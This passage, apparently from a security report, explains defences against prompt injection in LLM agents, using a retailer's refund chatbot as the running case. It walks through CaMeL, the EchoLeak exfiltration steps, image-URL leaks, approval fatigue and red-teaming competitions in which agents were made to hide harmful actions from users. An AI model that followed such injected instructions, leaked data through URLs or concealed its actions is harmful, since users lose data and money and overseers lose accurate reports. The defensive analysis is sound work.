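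The *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is a more flexible version. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never receives untrusted text. It calls on a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read that text. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, for instance, ordinary software stores it under a label such as `VAR1`. The privileged model can then use the label in a tool call to send a message, and the software inserts the address when it makes the call. An instruction hidden in the address therefore never reaches the privileged model.

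In *code-then-execute*, the privileged model writes a complete program instead of a list, so the plan can contain conditions and loops. CaMeL is an example.

*Context minimisation* deals with hostile users. Suppose a customer asks for the price of a grinder and adds text meant to get a 90% discount. The software has the model turn the message into a database query, then removes the whole message from the prompt, including the text about the discount. The model then writes its reply from the query's result alone.

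Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. Their ten case studies are worked designs rather than experiments, so the support for the patterns comes from reasoning about what information can reach each component. This is a reasonable basis because readers can check the reasoning without guessing how a model will respond to new wording, but it assumes that programmers build the separation correctly.

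### A refund request in CaMeL

CaMeL stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes it as a combination of Willison's dual LLM pattern and information-flow tracking, which computer security researchers have studied since the 1970s. The privileged model turns a trusted request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. Each value carries tags, called capabilities, that record its sources and who may read it. Before a tool runs, a policy checks the tags on its inputs and allows or denies the call.

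The retailer has to adapt this slightly. CaMeL expects a trusted request, and a customer's email is not one. The request therefore has to come from the retailer, as a standing instruction to answer each support email and to pay refunds only for goods the warehouse has received. From that instruction and the tool descriptions, the privileged model might write this simplified program:

```
email = read_email()
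form  = quarantined_model("Does the sender want a refund? Which order?", email)
order = look_up_order(form.order_number)
if form.wants_refund and order.status == "returned":
    refund(order.number, order.amount_paid)
reply = quarantined_model("Answer the sender's question.", email, product_pages)
send_email(email.sender, reply)
```

When the espresso email arrives, the program already exists. The quarantined model reads the hidden note and, in the worst case, believes all of it. The interpreter then holds these values:

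| Value | Content | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `form.wants_refund` | Yes | Email | Sender, retailer |
| `form.order_number` | 40718265 | Email | Sender, retailer |
| `order.status` | Delivered, not returned | Order database, using a number from the email | Account holder, retailer |
| `order.amount_paid` | £340 | Order database, using a number from the email | Account holder, retailer |
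| `reply` | An answer about descaling tablets | Email, product pages | Sender, retailer |

The interpreter checks the refund condition. The order record shows no return for the machine, so the interpreter skips the refund line and sends the reply. According to the hidden note, the record was out of date, but no step in the program uses that claim.

The tags matter more if the program also puts order details into the reply. Suppose an attacker writes in and gives Ana's order number. The order's permitted readers are Ana and the retailer. When the program tries to email the details to the attacker, the policy denies the call because the attacker is not a permitted reader.

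Someone has to write these policies, and an overly strict one would make the chatbot useless. The email determines which order the program looks up, so a ban on all influence from outsiders would block every refund. The retailer needs a policy that lets customers supply the number of their own order but requires the status and amount to match the database record for that order. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such systems mathematically, gives a similar example in which an assistant sends a meeting reminder to an address taken from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label, but the policy allows the message because the subject and body are trusted.

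This program is so predictable that a programmer could write it once and do without the privileged model. Checking the return status inside the refund tool would also stop the espresso attack. CaMeL is more useful when requests vary too much for anyone to write the programs in advance, as they do for an office assistant.

### Tests on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace in which Nasr and colleagues tested filters. According to *PromptArmor* (2025), software compares the final state of the simulated environment with the state expected if the user's task succeeded, and does the same for the attacker's task. This gives the rate of user tasks completed and the attack success rate.

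AgentDojo includes four kinds of attack. One tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, another imitates a system message, and a third presents the injection as an important message. The fourth adds details such as the user's name to make the message more convincing. All four are fixed templates, so they have the weaknesses of any fixed test.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another system-level defence, DRIFT, with newer models. Across nine combinations of defence and model, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, and usually less than 2%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, they succeeded 35% or 50% of the time, depending on the test. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack varied much more across the combinations, from 26% to 67%, compared with 63% for undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. A deployer who chose an unsuitable model would therefore get good security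 but an assistant that failed at most tasks.

CaMeL also makes each task more expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections: Are Firewalls All You Need, or Stronger Benchmarks?*, a 2025 research paper, measured CaMeL's token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The median task needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as without a defence, the largest increase of any defence compared. Since model suppliers usually charge by the token, the retailer's bill for each message would nearly triple. The bill would still be small compared with a £340 refund, but it adds up over 100,000 messages.

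That comparison favours a simpler defence, the Sanitizer, and reports similar or better security with far less input text, though with almost as many output tokens. But similar scores on AgentDojo do not establish similar protection, because a success rate cannot measure CaMeL's main advantage, which is that it makes some attacks impossible however the attacker words them.

Some of the lost usefulness comes from having to plan without seeing tool results. An ordinary agent can look at a result before deciding how to use it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for the result before the tool has run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents that exchange messages, found that this fails unless the tool descriptions specify the format of the results, which AgentDojo's default descriptions do not. The researchers added the formats, as the original tests of CaMeL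 had done, and regard this as a modest job that a deployer does once. That seems right for a shop with three tools, but it would be harder for an agent that discovers new tools while it works, which is one of the practices the NSA worries about.

The tags also work badly for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A refund tool has one purpose, so a programmer can write a policy for it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the same click can cancel a payment or confirm it, depending on what is on the screen. The planning half of the design still works for such agents, but policies on where data may flow are difficult to apply.

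### What the guarantee covers

Separating the models guarantees *control-flow integrity*. The privileged model never receives untrusted text, so that text cannot add a tool call to the program or change the order of its steps. In the retailer's program, an email cannot trigger a second refund or an extra order look-up.

CaMeL also uses tags and policies to restrict where untrusted data can go. *The LLMbda Calculus* states the property exactly: changing data labelled as untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. If the espresso buyer rewrote the email a thousand times, every value that passed the test would stay the same. Extra attempts therefore don't help the attacker, as they would against a detector that stops 95% of attacks. The guarantee holds only if the software attaches the right labels, the policies test the right values and the interpreter has no bugs.

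Several kinds of manipulation remain possible. In one, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls *branch steering*, untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs. Suppose the retailer's instruction were to offer a £20 voucher to any customer whose email describes a ruined dinner party. Attackers could not add a new action to the program, but they could get the voucher by making up such a story. When reviewing a program, the retailer should therefore assume that an attacker chooses the branch whenever a condition depends on what a customer wrote.

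An attacker can also change the content of an action that the program allows. The assistant that emails John Doe his colleague's schedule will send it only to John Doe, but a hostile calendar entry could add a request that John approve an invoice. A strict policy could block any email that contains untrusted text, but most calendars contain text written by other people, so the policy would also block most legitimate schedules.

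None of these designs guarantees that the chatbot's answer is true. If a fake review claims that the manufacturer has recalled a grinder, the quarantined model may repeat this to Ana, who buys a different one. She has been misled even though no tool did anything it shouldn't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same problem in software that screens CVs. A privileged model can write a template that compares two candidates' years of experience, and quarantined models can fill in the numbers, but a CV can still trick the model reading it into reporting too many years. The researchers suggest showing the recruiter which passage each answer came from, which helps only if the recruiter reads it.

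The trusted request is also a weak point. If an employee copies text that an attacker planted on a website into an instruction to the assistant, the privileged model treats the attacker's words as the employee's own. A mistake in the program can also cause harm without any attacker.

### Assistants that have to act on strangers' requests

Privilege separation works best when a trusted person decides what to do and untrusted text supplies only facts. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, it has a fundamental limitation when the untrusted text itself specifies the actions needed. For example, if an employee tells an assistant to do whatever a supplier's email asks, the privileged model can't plan the task without reading the email, and letting it read the email removes the separation.

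An assistant that replies to email can be hard to secure even when its steps are known. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider one that must read a message, find the information the sender wants in the user's recent email, and send it. The plan is always the same, but the attacker's message determines what the assistant searches for. A hidden injection could make it collect extra confidential material and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. Denying the quarantined model tools does not prevent this, because the model must read private email to write the reply.

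CaMeL's reader tags could stop the leak by blocking any reply that contains text the sender isn't allowed to read. But the user wanted to send something from private correspondence, so the policy would also block the legitimate answer unless someone first decided what the sender may know. If the sender is a known client, the user could list the project folders the client may see and let the assistant search only those. If the sender is unknown, the user would have to read the draft and might still miss the hidden characters.

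The retailer's problem is easier because all its customers have roughly the same rights. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture shop's chatbot whose actions, such as filing returns and cancelling orders, are all ones customers could do themselves on the website. That fits the privilege-drop rule, provided the chatbot can act only on the logged-in customer's orders. The researchers rate the risk from the shop's own documents as low, but assume these do not include product reviews. The kitchen retailer's product pages do include reviews, so it should remove them or process them separately.

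Under this design, a customer who writes "Please send the replacement to my office" gets a link to log in and confirm the address. The model translates the message into one of a list of actions, each of which the retailer would accept from any customer, even a dishonest one. For refunds on returned goods, the facts come from the order database, and the customer's account of events has no effect.

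That leaves claims for which no record exists. When a customer writes that a grinder arrived broken, the only evidence may be the email and a photograph, and the chatbot cannot be useful without giving some weight to what a stranger says. Separating the models doesn't help if the customer is lying, because the lie contains no hidden instruction, and the customer could tell a human agent the same lie. The retailer could pay small claims automatically, up to a limit for each customer, and send the rest to staff. It would lose some money to fraud, but the limit would cap how much each account could take.

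## Checks between the model's output and its effect

A chatbot with few tools can still misuse the ones it has. All of the model's output passes through ordinary software before it reaches a customer's screen, a mail server or the refund tool, and the retailer can put checks there. The software can apply fixed rules to the output or hold an action until an employee approves it.

Microsoft (2025) prefers to protect its own products with fixed rules where possible, because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails. It asks for the user's consent when it cannot sufficiently detect or reduce a risk in other ways. In its advice to developers, Microsoft describes verifying risky actions with the user as the last line of defence.

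### Validating output

A program that uses the model's output should treat it like text typed by a stranger. The refund tool, for example, can reject any call with a negative amount or an order number that isn't eight digits. The chat window can display any code in a reply as plain text so the customer's browser doesn't run it. These checks work regardless of what caused the model to write the output.

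ANSSI recommends filters that search replies for private details, project references and information about the model itself. It also suggests a maximum length for replies, which limits how much one leak can contain. If the service is open to the public, ANSSI wants the deployer to validate replies before users see them. It also tells developers not to let AI-written code run automatically in their development environment.

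Under the heading "Validate outputs", ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies recommend a different kind of check, in which organisations confirm critical facts against several sources and have redundant agents check each other's work. Comparing a refund request with the warehouse record, for example, would stop the espresso attack. A second agent would add less, because the false note in the email might mislead it too.

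### Links and images that carry data out

A web address can carry data as well as a destination. When a browser displays a picture from another site, it sends that site a request containing the picture's full address. If an attacker gets a chatbot to write someone's private details into the address of a picture on the attacker's server, the browser sends those details to the server when it loads the picture, without the user clicking anything. An ordinary link can send the same details, but only if the user clicks it.

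Suppose Ana is logged in to the retailer's website and asks the model about a coffee grinder, and one of the grinder's reviews contains an injection. The model answers her question and adds a tiny image from the reviewer's server, with Ana's home address in the image's URL. When Ana's browser tries to load the image, it sends her home address to the reviewer's server.

The retailer can prevent this by limiting its chat window to text and links to its own pages. The retailer's software can add any product photographs without using an address the model wrote. Checkmarx, a security company, quotes Google as saying that its software for the Gemini assistant similarly identifies images from external addresses and does not display them.

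Blocking images and links does not prevent every data leak. Microsoft points out that a tool can also leak data, for instance by writing it to a public code repository. Even a harmless tool can reveal one bit of information if an attacker can observe whether the application called it.

The agencies say less about these checks than about access rights. ANSSI warned in 2024 that an attacker could insert malicious web addresses into an AI system's responses, but neither its guide nor the six agencies' guidance mentions images that load automatically. The six agencies recommend data loss prevention controls "specifically tuned to AI agent behaviours", but don't specify what those controls are.

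### Network limits and sandboxes

Denying network access by default means blocking every connection except those on an approved list, or *allowlist*. ANSSI asks organisations to document and approve all network traffic between an AI system and other resources, and to filter it strictly. The NCSC's more detailed interim advice of August 2026 recommends denying access by default where possible, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Where an allowlist gives too little control, an organisation can use a proxy, a program that relays requests and can hold unusual ones for manual approval.

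The NCSC also describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no external network access and runs its model locally. An organisation that uses a supplier's hosted model cannot reach the strictest level, because it has to send every prompt to the supplier.

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files, programs and network resources the software inside it can reach. In the 2023 attack on MathGPT, a sandbox containing no secrets would have kept the host system's key out of reach unless the code escaped. To make escapes harder, the NCSC recommends using several layers of isolation and regularly checking their configuration. For particularly high-risk work, it prefers a disconnected environment with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand.

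Press reports differ on how widely the sandboxing advice applies. Turner writes that agents should always run in sandboxes, while Infosecurity Magazine links robust sandboxes to higher-risk deployments. Both could be right if every agent needs some isolation and risky ones need more. The six agencies recommend isolation "where possible". ANSSI wants to separate the AI system from other applications so that an attacker who compromises it cannot easily reach them.

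Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability. That is less of a burden for the retailer, whose chatbot needs to reach only the model supplier, the order database, the payment provider and the mail server. But the mail server will deliver to any address, so letting the chatbot connect to it would undo much of the sandbox's benefit. The email tool therefore needs its own rule, such as sending order details only to the address on the customer's account.

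### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, officially CVE-2025-32711, was the flaw that let an outsider's email extract private information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public accounts:

1. An outsider emails an employee. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the employee, and Microsoft's injection detector misses them.
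2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions.
3. Copilot's reply includes an image whose web address contains confidential text. Microsoft's software removes ordinary links to outside sites, but it does not recognise the less common format used here.
4. The employee's program tries to load the image. It blocks unknown sites but permits a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web content on request. That service passes the address, with the confidential text in it, to the attacker's server.

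The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most.

Two of the safeguards that failed, the link filter and the list of permitted sites, were deterministic rules, which protect only against the cases their designers thought of. Both worked as programmed, but the filter covered only one way of writing a link, and a permitted site would forward requests to sites not on the list.

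ANSSI's guide, published nine months before Aim Security's report, said that responses should be as simple as possible, "character strings only". ANSSI was concerned that scores and other internal details could help someone steal the model. If Microsoft had applied this advice literally, it would also have prevented the automatic leak, because a program that displays replies as plain text does not load images.

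The table compares this and the agencies' other recommendations with what happened.

| Check | Who recommends it | Likely effect on EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting injections in incoming text | ASD's ACSC and partners | None. Microsoft had a detector and the email got past it |
| Searching replies for sensitive information | ANSSI | Doubtful. The filter would have to recognise the information inside a web address |
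| Limiting the length of replies | ANSSI | Less data per reply, but a password is short |
| Plain-text replies | ANSSI, for another reason | Stops the image from loading |
| Allowlist of network destinations | NCSC, in August 2026 | Depends on the list. Microsoft's included the Teams service |
| Sandbox around the agent | NCSC, in August 2026 | None by itself. The employee's program loaded the image |
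| Human approval before data leaves | ASD's ACSC and partners | Uncertain. The request went to a Microsoft address |

Reddy and Gujral made a similar comparison, also by reasoning and without running experiments. They expect strict limits on where images can load from to stop the automatic leak, but they do not expect tagging outside text or scanning outgoing traffic for personal data to stop it. They are more confident about human approval, and give the example of a user being asked whether Copilot may fetch a page from attacker.com. But in the real attack the request went to a Teams address, and most employees would have approved it.

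Microsoft deployed its server-side fix in May 2025, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. Microsoft said in July 2025 that when someone reports such a leak, it tries to block the whole class, including variants. That policy is the right one because EchoLeak depended on a variant, but outsiders cannot easily check how completely Microsoft carries it out.

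Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a product in use. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". He says such attacks require a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Copilot has to read both private files and incoming email to be useful, so blocking its ways of sending data out would limit it least. Kohlrausch and Keil (2026), in *Der Feind im Large Language Modell*, a talk for Germany's research network, likewise advise avoiding network connections, especially to the internet. They note that Copilot's web searches are another outside connection, which a ban on images would leave open.

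### When a person has to decide

Some actions pass every fixed rule and are still wrong. For example, if a customer really ordered a grinder but falsely claims it arrived broken, a £90 refund is valid output. The agencies want a person to decide on actions that could do serious damage.

ANSSI says an AI system must not be able to carry out critical actions automatically. Its examples include banking transactions, publishing content, creating privileged user accounts and anything with a physical effect on people. The rule concerns decisions with a major impact, so it would not obviously cover something as small as an £8 refund.

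The six agencies want a human to approve every high-impact action before the agent takes it. They recommend checkpoints for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should be quarantined until someone has reviewed it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because if the agent decided, the note in the espresso email could lead it to treat a £340 refund as routine.

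In its August 2026 advice, the NCSC distinguishes three arrangements. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each action beforehand. With a human *on* the loop, a person watches and can intervene, and with a human *out of* the loop, nobody reviews the actions. Turner reports that the NCSC also wants an agent's instructions to state when it should stop and ask for approval. That instruction alone would leave the decision to the agent, because the model may not follow its prompt. The NCSC adds that organisations should not rely on prompting alone. The retailer should therefore put its approval rule in the refund tool's code and not rely on any mention of it in the system prompt for enforcement.

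ICAEW reports that the UK's AI Security Institute considered human review critical to limiting the damage in the incident that preceded the NCSC's advice. It also cites the view that, with more capable agents, human vigilance matters more than technical barriers. That view is hard to accept as a general rule, given measurements of how people respond to approval prompts.

### Approval by habit

Most of the data come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic found that this led to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

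Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

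Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. But they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make theirs look ordinary.

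Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many people avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, examined 290 user reports of problems and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The study covers only reported problems, so it cannot establish how often automatic approval leads to one.

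In 31 of the reports, the approval prompt showed the user a command but not what the command would do to their files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code `setup.py` contains to run. Paying closer attention would not help a user who can see only the command.

### Fewer prompts

Supporters of human approval can reply that these studies tested a bad way of asking for it. A person may take each decision seriously when there are ten a day, but can't when there are hundreds. Limiting the number then requires a way to choose which decisions to send to a person.

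*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes three arrangements for a simulated day in which an assistant takes 18 actions. In the first, the user allows or denies each action. In the second, the assistant does whatever it judges to fit the request and asks when it is unsure. In the third, the user writes standing rules beforehand for what the assistant does automatically and when it has to ask. The second arrangement conflicts with the six agencies' advice because the assistant decides when to seek approval. Standing rules, such as a refund threshold, are consistent with that advice.

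An automated reviewer can also reduce the number of approval prompts. Anthropic's reviewer blocks actions that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

To test such reviewers against prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models using the check. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, so the test shows little about what the check added. The test shows more about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model and not against any system in the test, so an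 attacker who adapted to those systems might have succeeded more often.

An automated reviewer is still a probabilistic safeguard. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to defeat Anthropic's check. The check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is close to the agencies' rule.

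### Descriptions people can judge

People may review more carefully when they can understand what they are approving. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign of closer scrutiny. Some of the difference must have another cause, since users can reject a safe plan because they want something else.

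*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested the idea more directly by comparing a log of events with an approval screen that contained the same evidence but explained the consequence of the action. People using the screen understood the situation better and decided faster. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure about that difference. The screen's design follows four principles: restate what the user intended, tie the approval to the exact action, describe the combined consequence and let the reviewer check each claim.

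According to the same study, actions that are each permissible can add up to something forbidden. This matters for any threshold, because a reviewer who sees the actions one at a time may approve them all.

### Actions that can be undone

A wrongly approved action does less harm if someone can reverse it. The six agencies recommend being able to audit and reverse an agent's actions after it finishes a task, and say that human approval matters most for actions that are hard to reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that users care about whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. It also found that they watch an agent less closely when they are tired or short of time, so it recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions.

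Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which drafts an email but leaves the user to send it. A deleted file can stay in a recycling folder for a month. Delay doesn't help with leaked data, which nobody can get back.

### A threshold for refunds

Suppose the retailer pays 800 refunds a month. Of these, 600 are for £50 or less and average £20, and the other 200 are larger. If staff had to approve every refund, at two minutes each, the work would take nearly 27 hours a month, mostly on honest requests for small sums. If they had to approve only refunds over £50, they would review 200 a month, or about ten each working day, in under seven hours.

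The espresso buyer's £340 request would then go to a person. But the retailer's tool can also refund part of an order, and seven refunds of just under £50 would return the whole £340. The threshold should therefore apply to a customer's total refunds over, say, three months. Someone could still open many accounts, so the retailer also needs the daily cap of £500 on automatic refunds. Ordinary small refunds come to about £400 a day, which leaves a little room. Once the day's total reaches the cap, all further refunds wait for staff.

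The software can hold each refund below the threshold for 24 hours before paying it. A member of staff can then review the day's list in a few minutes and cancel anything odd, such as nine claims for broken £8 whisks from accounts opened that morning. This pattern would be hard to spot if the claims appeared in nine separate prompts over the day.

Above the threshold, much depends on what the reviewer sees. A prompt that reads `refund(40718265, 340.00)` invites a reflexive click. A better one would read:

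> This action would refund £340.00, the full price of an espresso machine, to the customer's card. The machine was delivered a week ago. The warehouse record lists it as **not returned**, but the customer's email says it has been returned.

The software should fill in this screen from the order database and label the customer's claim as a claim. If the chatbot wrote the summary, the hidden note could get it to write that the warehouse had confirmed the return. The approval should cover only this order and this amount, so the model cannot change either afterwards.

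Staff might do better with this screen than the testers did with theirs, because it shows them the contradiction and they see ten requests a day rather than fifty in one sitting. But the retailer shouldn't assume they will, because if staff caught only 13.6% of fraudulent requests, about 86 in every 100 would still be paid. Where the order database can show that a claim is false, the refund tool should refuse payment without waiting for staff, who should spend their time on claims that no record can check, such as the broken grinder.

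## Testing and monitoring

The retailer has limited its chatbot's tools and set a threshold for refunds, but it doesn't know how often a hostile email would still get the chatbot to break its instructions. Testing before release can give an estimate, and monitoring afterward may reveal attacks that the tests missed.

### Before release

*Threat modelling* means working out who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies advise operators to do this with up-to-date public catalogues of attacks on AI, such as MITRE ATLAS. The retailer could list on one page who might want refunds or home addresses and where their text can enter the prompt.

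*Red teaming* means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. The six agencies want organisations to test agents in a sandbox before release and to run further red-team exercises during operation. They also recommend evaluating agents repeatedly, with different tools and degrees of independence, because both can affect how an agent behaves. They suggest collecting several responses to the same prompt, since a model that ignores an injection once may follow it the next time.

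The retailer could connect a copy of its chatbot to a dummy refund tool that records each call and pays nothing. It could then write 50 versions of the false note about the espresso machine, send each one to the copy 20 times and count the refund calls. A small program could repeat these 1,000 runs whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and testers have to decide what counts as a success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of DeepSeek Harness, software for running AI agents, each scored by two judges. The judges nearly agreed on how often attacks fully succeeded, at 5.6% and 5.3%. With partial compliance included, the rates were about 8% and 13%.

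A rate of zero needs care too. If none of *n* independent runs succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

at the usual 95% confidence level. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences, gives the limit for 40 runs as 8.8%. For the retailer's 1,000 runs it would be about 0.4%, although repeating 50 notes reveals less than sending 1,000 different ones. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test.

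### The arithmetic of repetition

Repeated attempts wear down a whole chatbot in the same way as they do a detector. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
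| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If an attacker's success rate is cut to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This is a serious obstacle for someone writing emails by hand, but a minor one for someone using a program to send them.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that injection attempts against one small open model were nearly independent, meaning that the result of one barely affected the chances of the next. The model obeyed at least one injection in ten attempts 99.6% of the time. The figure fell to 93.6% when the attacker sent the same prompt each time.

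The formula can be badly wrong when *p* is an average over situations that differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has succeeded in only one of them. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, showed a similar pattern. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

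The formula also fails if the attacker learns between attempts, or if the deployer makes later attempts less likely to succeed, for instance by closing the attacker's account.

### Government tests of agent hijacking

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. *Agent hijacking* is its term for indirect prompt injection against agents. The institute used AgentDojo to test an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

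The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so a supplier that tested only known attacks could have reported an accurate figure that greatly understated the risk. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the target.

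CAISI also measured success rates for five of the attacker's goals separately. One goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average success rate across the five was 57%, but the average does not show how much the rates differed or how much worse some outcomes would be. The retailer should likewise report refunds and leaked addresses separately, because a low rate for leaks may matter more than a high rate for £8 refunds.

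The average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each goal to 80% with 25. Under the repetition formula, two attempts would have been enough to reach 80%, so some goals were evidently much harder to achieve than others. Repetition still made the agent look considerably less safe than a single attempt did.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many more attackers than a government team can. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted one in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK institute and several AI developers. The UK and US institutes coordinated the judging. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

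Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The difference was larger when the goal was a forbidden action: 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct attacks. This was not a controlled comparison, because participants chose where to spend their effort, but it is a reason for the retailer to test its inbox as thoroughly as its chat window.

The published overall success rate was 12.7%, calculated per user session. One session can contain several attempts, and the rate per attempt was 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). A buyer comparing two suppliers' rates would need to know which denominator each had used.

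A second competition, in late 2025, required attackers to hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The researchers included staff from both government institutes and from companies whose models were tested. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker's marketing email had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model judged whether the reply concealed it.

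CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stressed that attackers beat every model at least once and that more capable models were not always more secure. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, with little sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

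Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. However, the rates leave out attacks that caused the harm without hiding it, which can still benefit an attacker. The espresso buyer, for example, would still gain from a £340 refund if the chatbot mentioned it. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the harmful action, and only about half of those also hid it in the chatbot's reply.

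Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week contest with prizes for injections against deployed agent products. This should give better evidence of a product's combined defences than testing the model alone.

### Figures from developers

Developers publish their own safety results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes a test that Gray Swan ran with 1,804 attacks from its competitions. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once.

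| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

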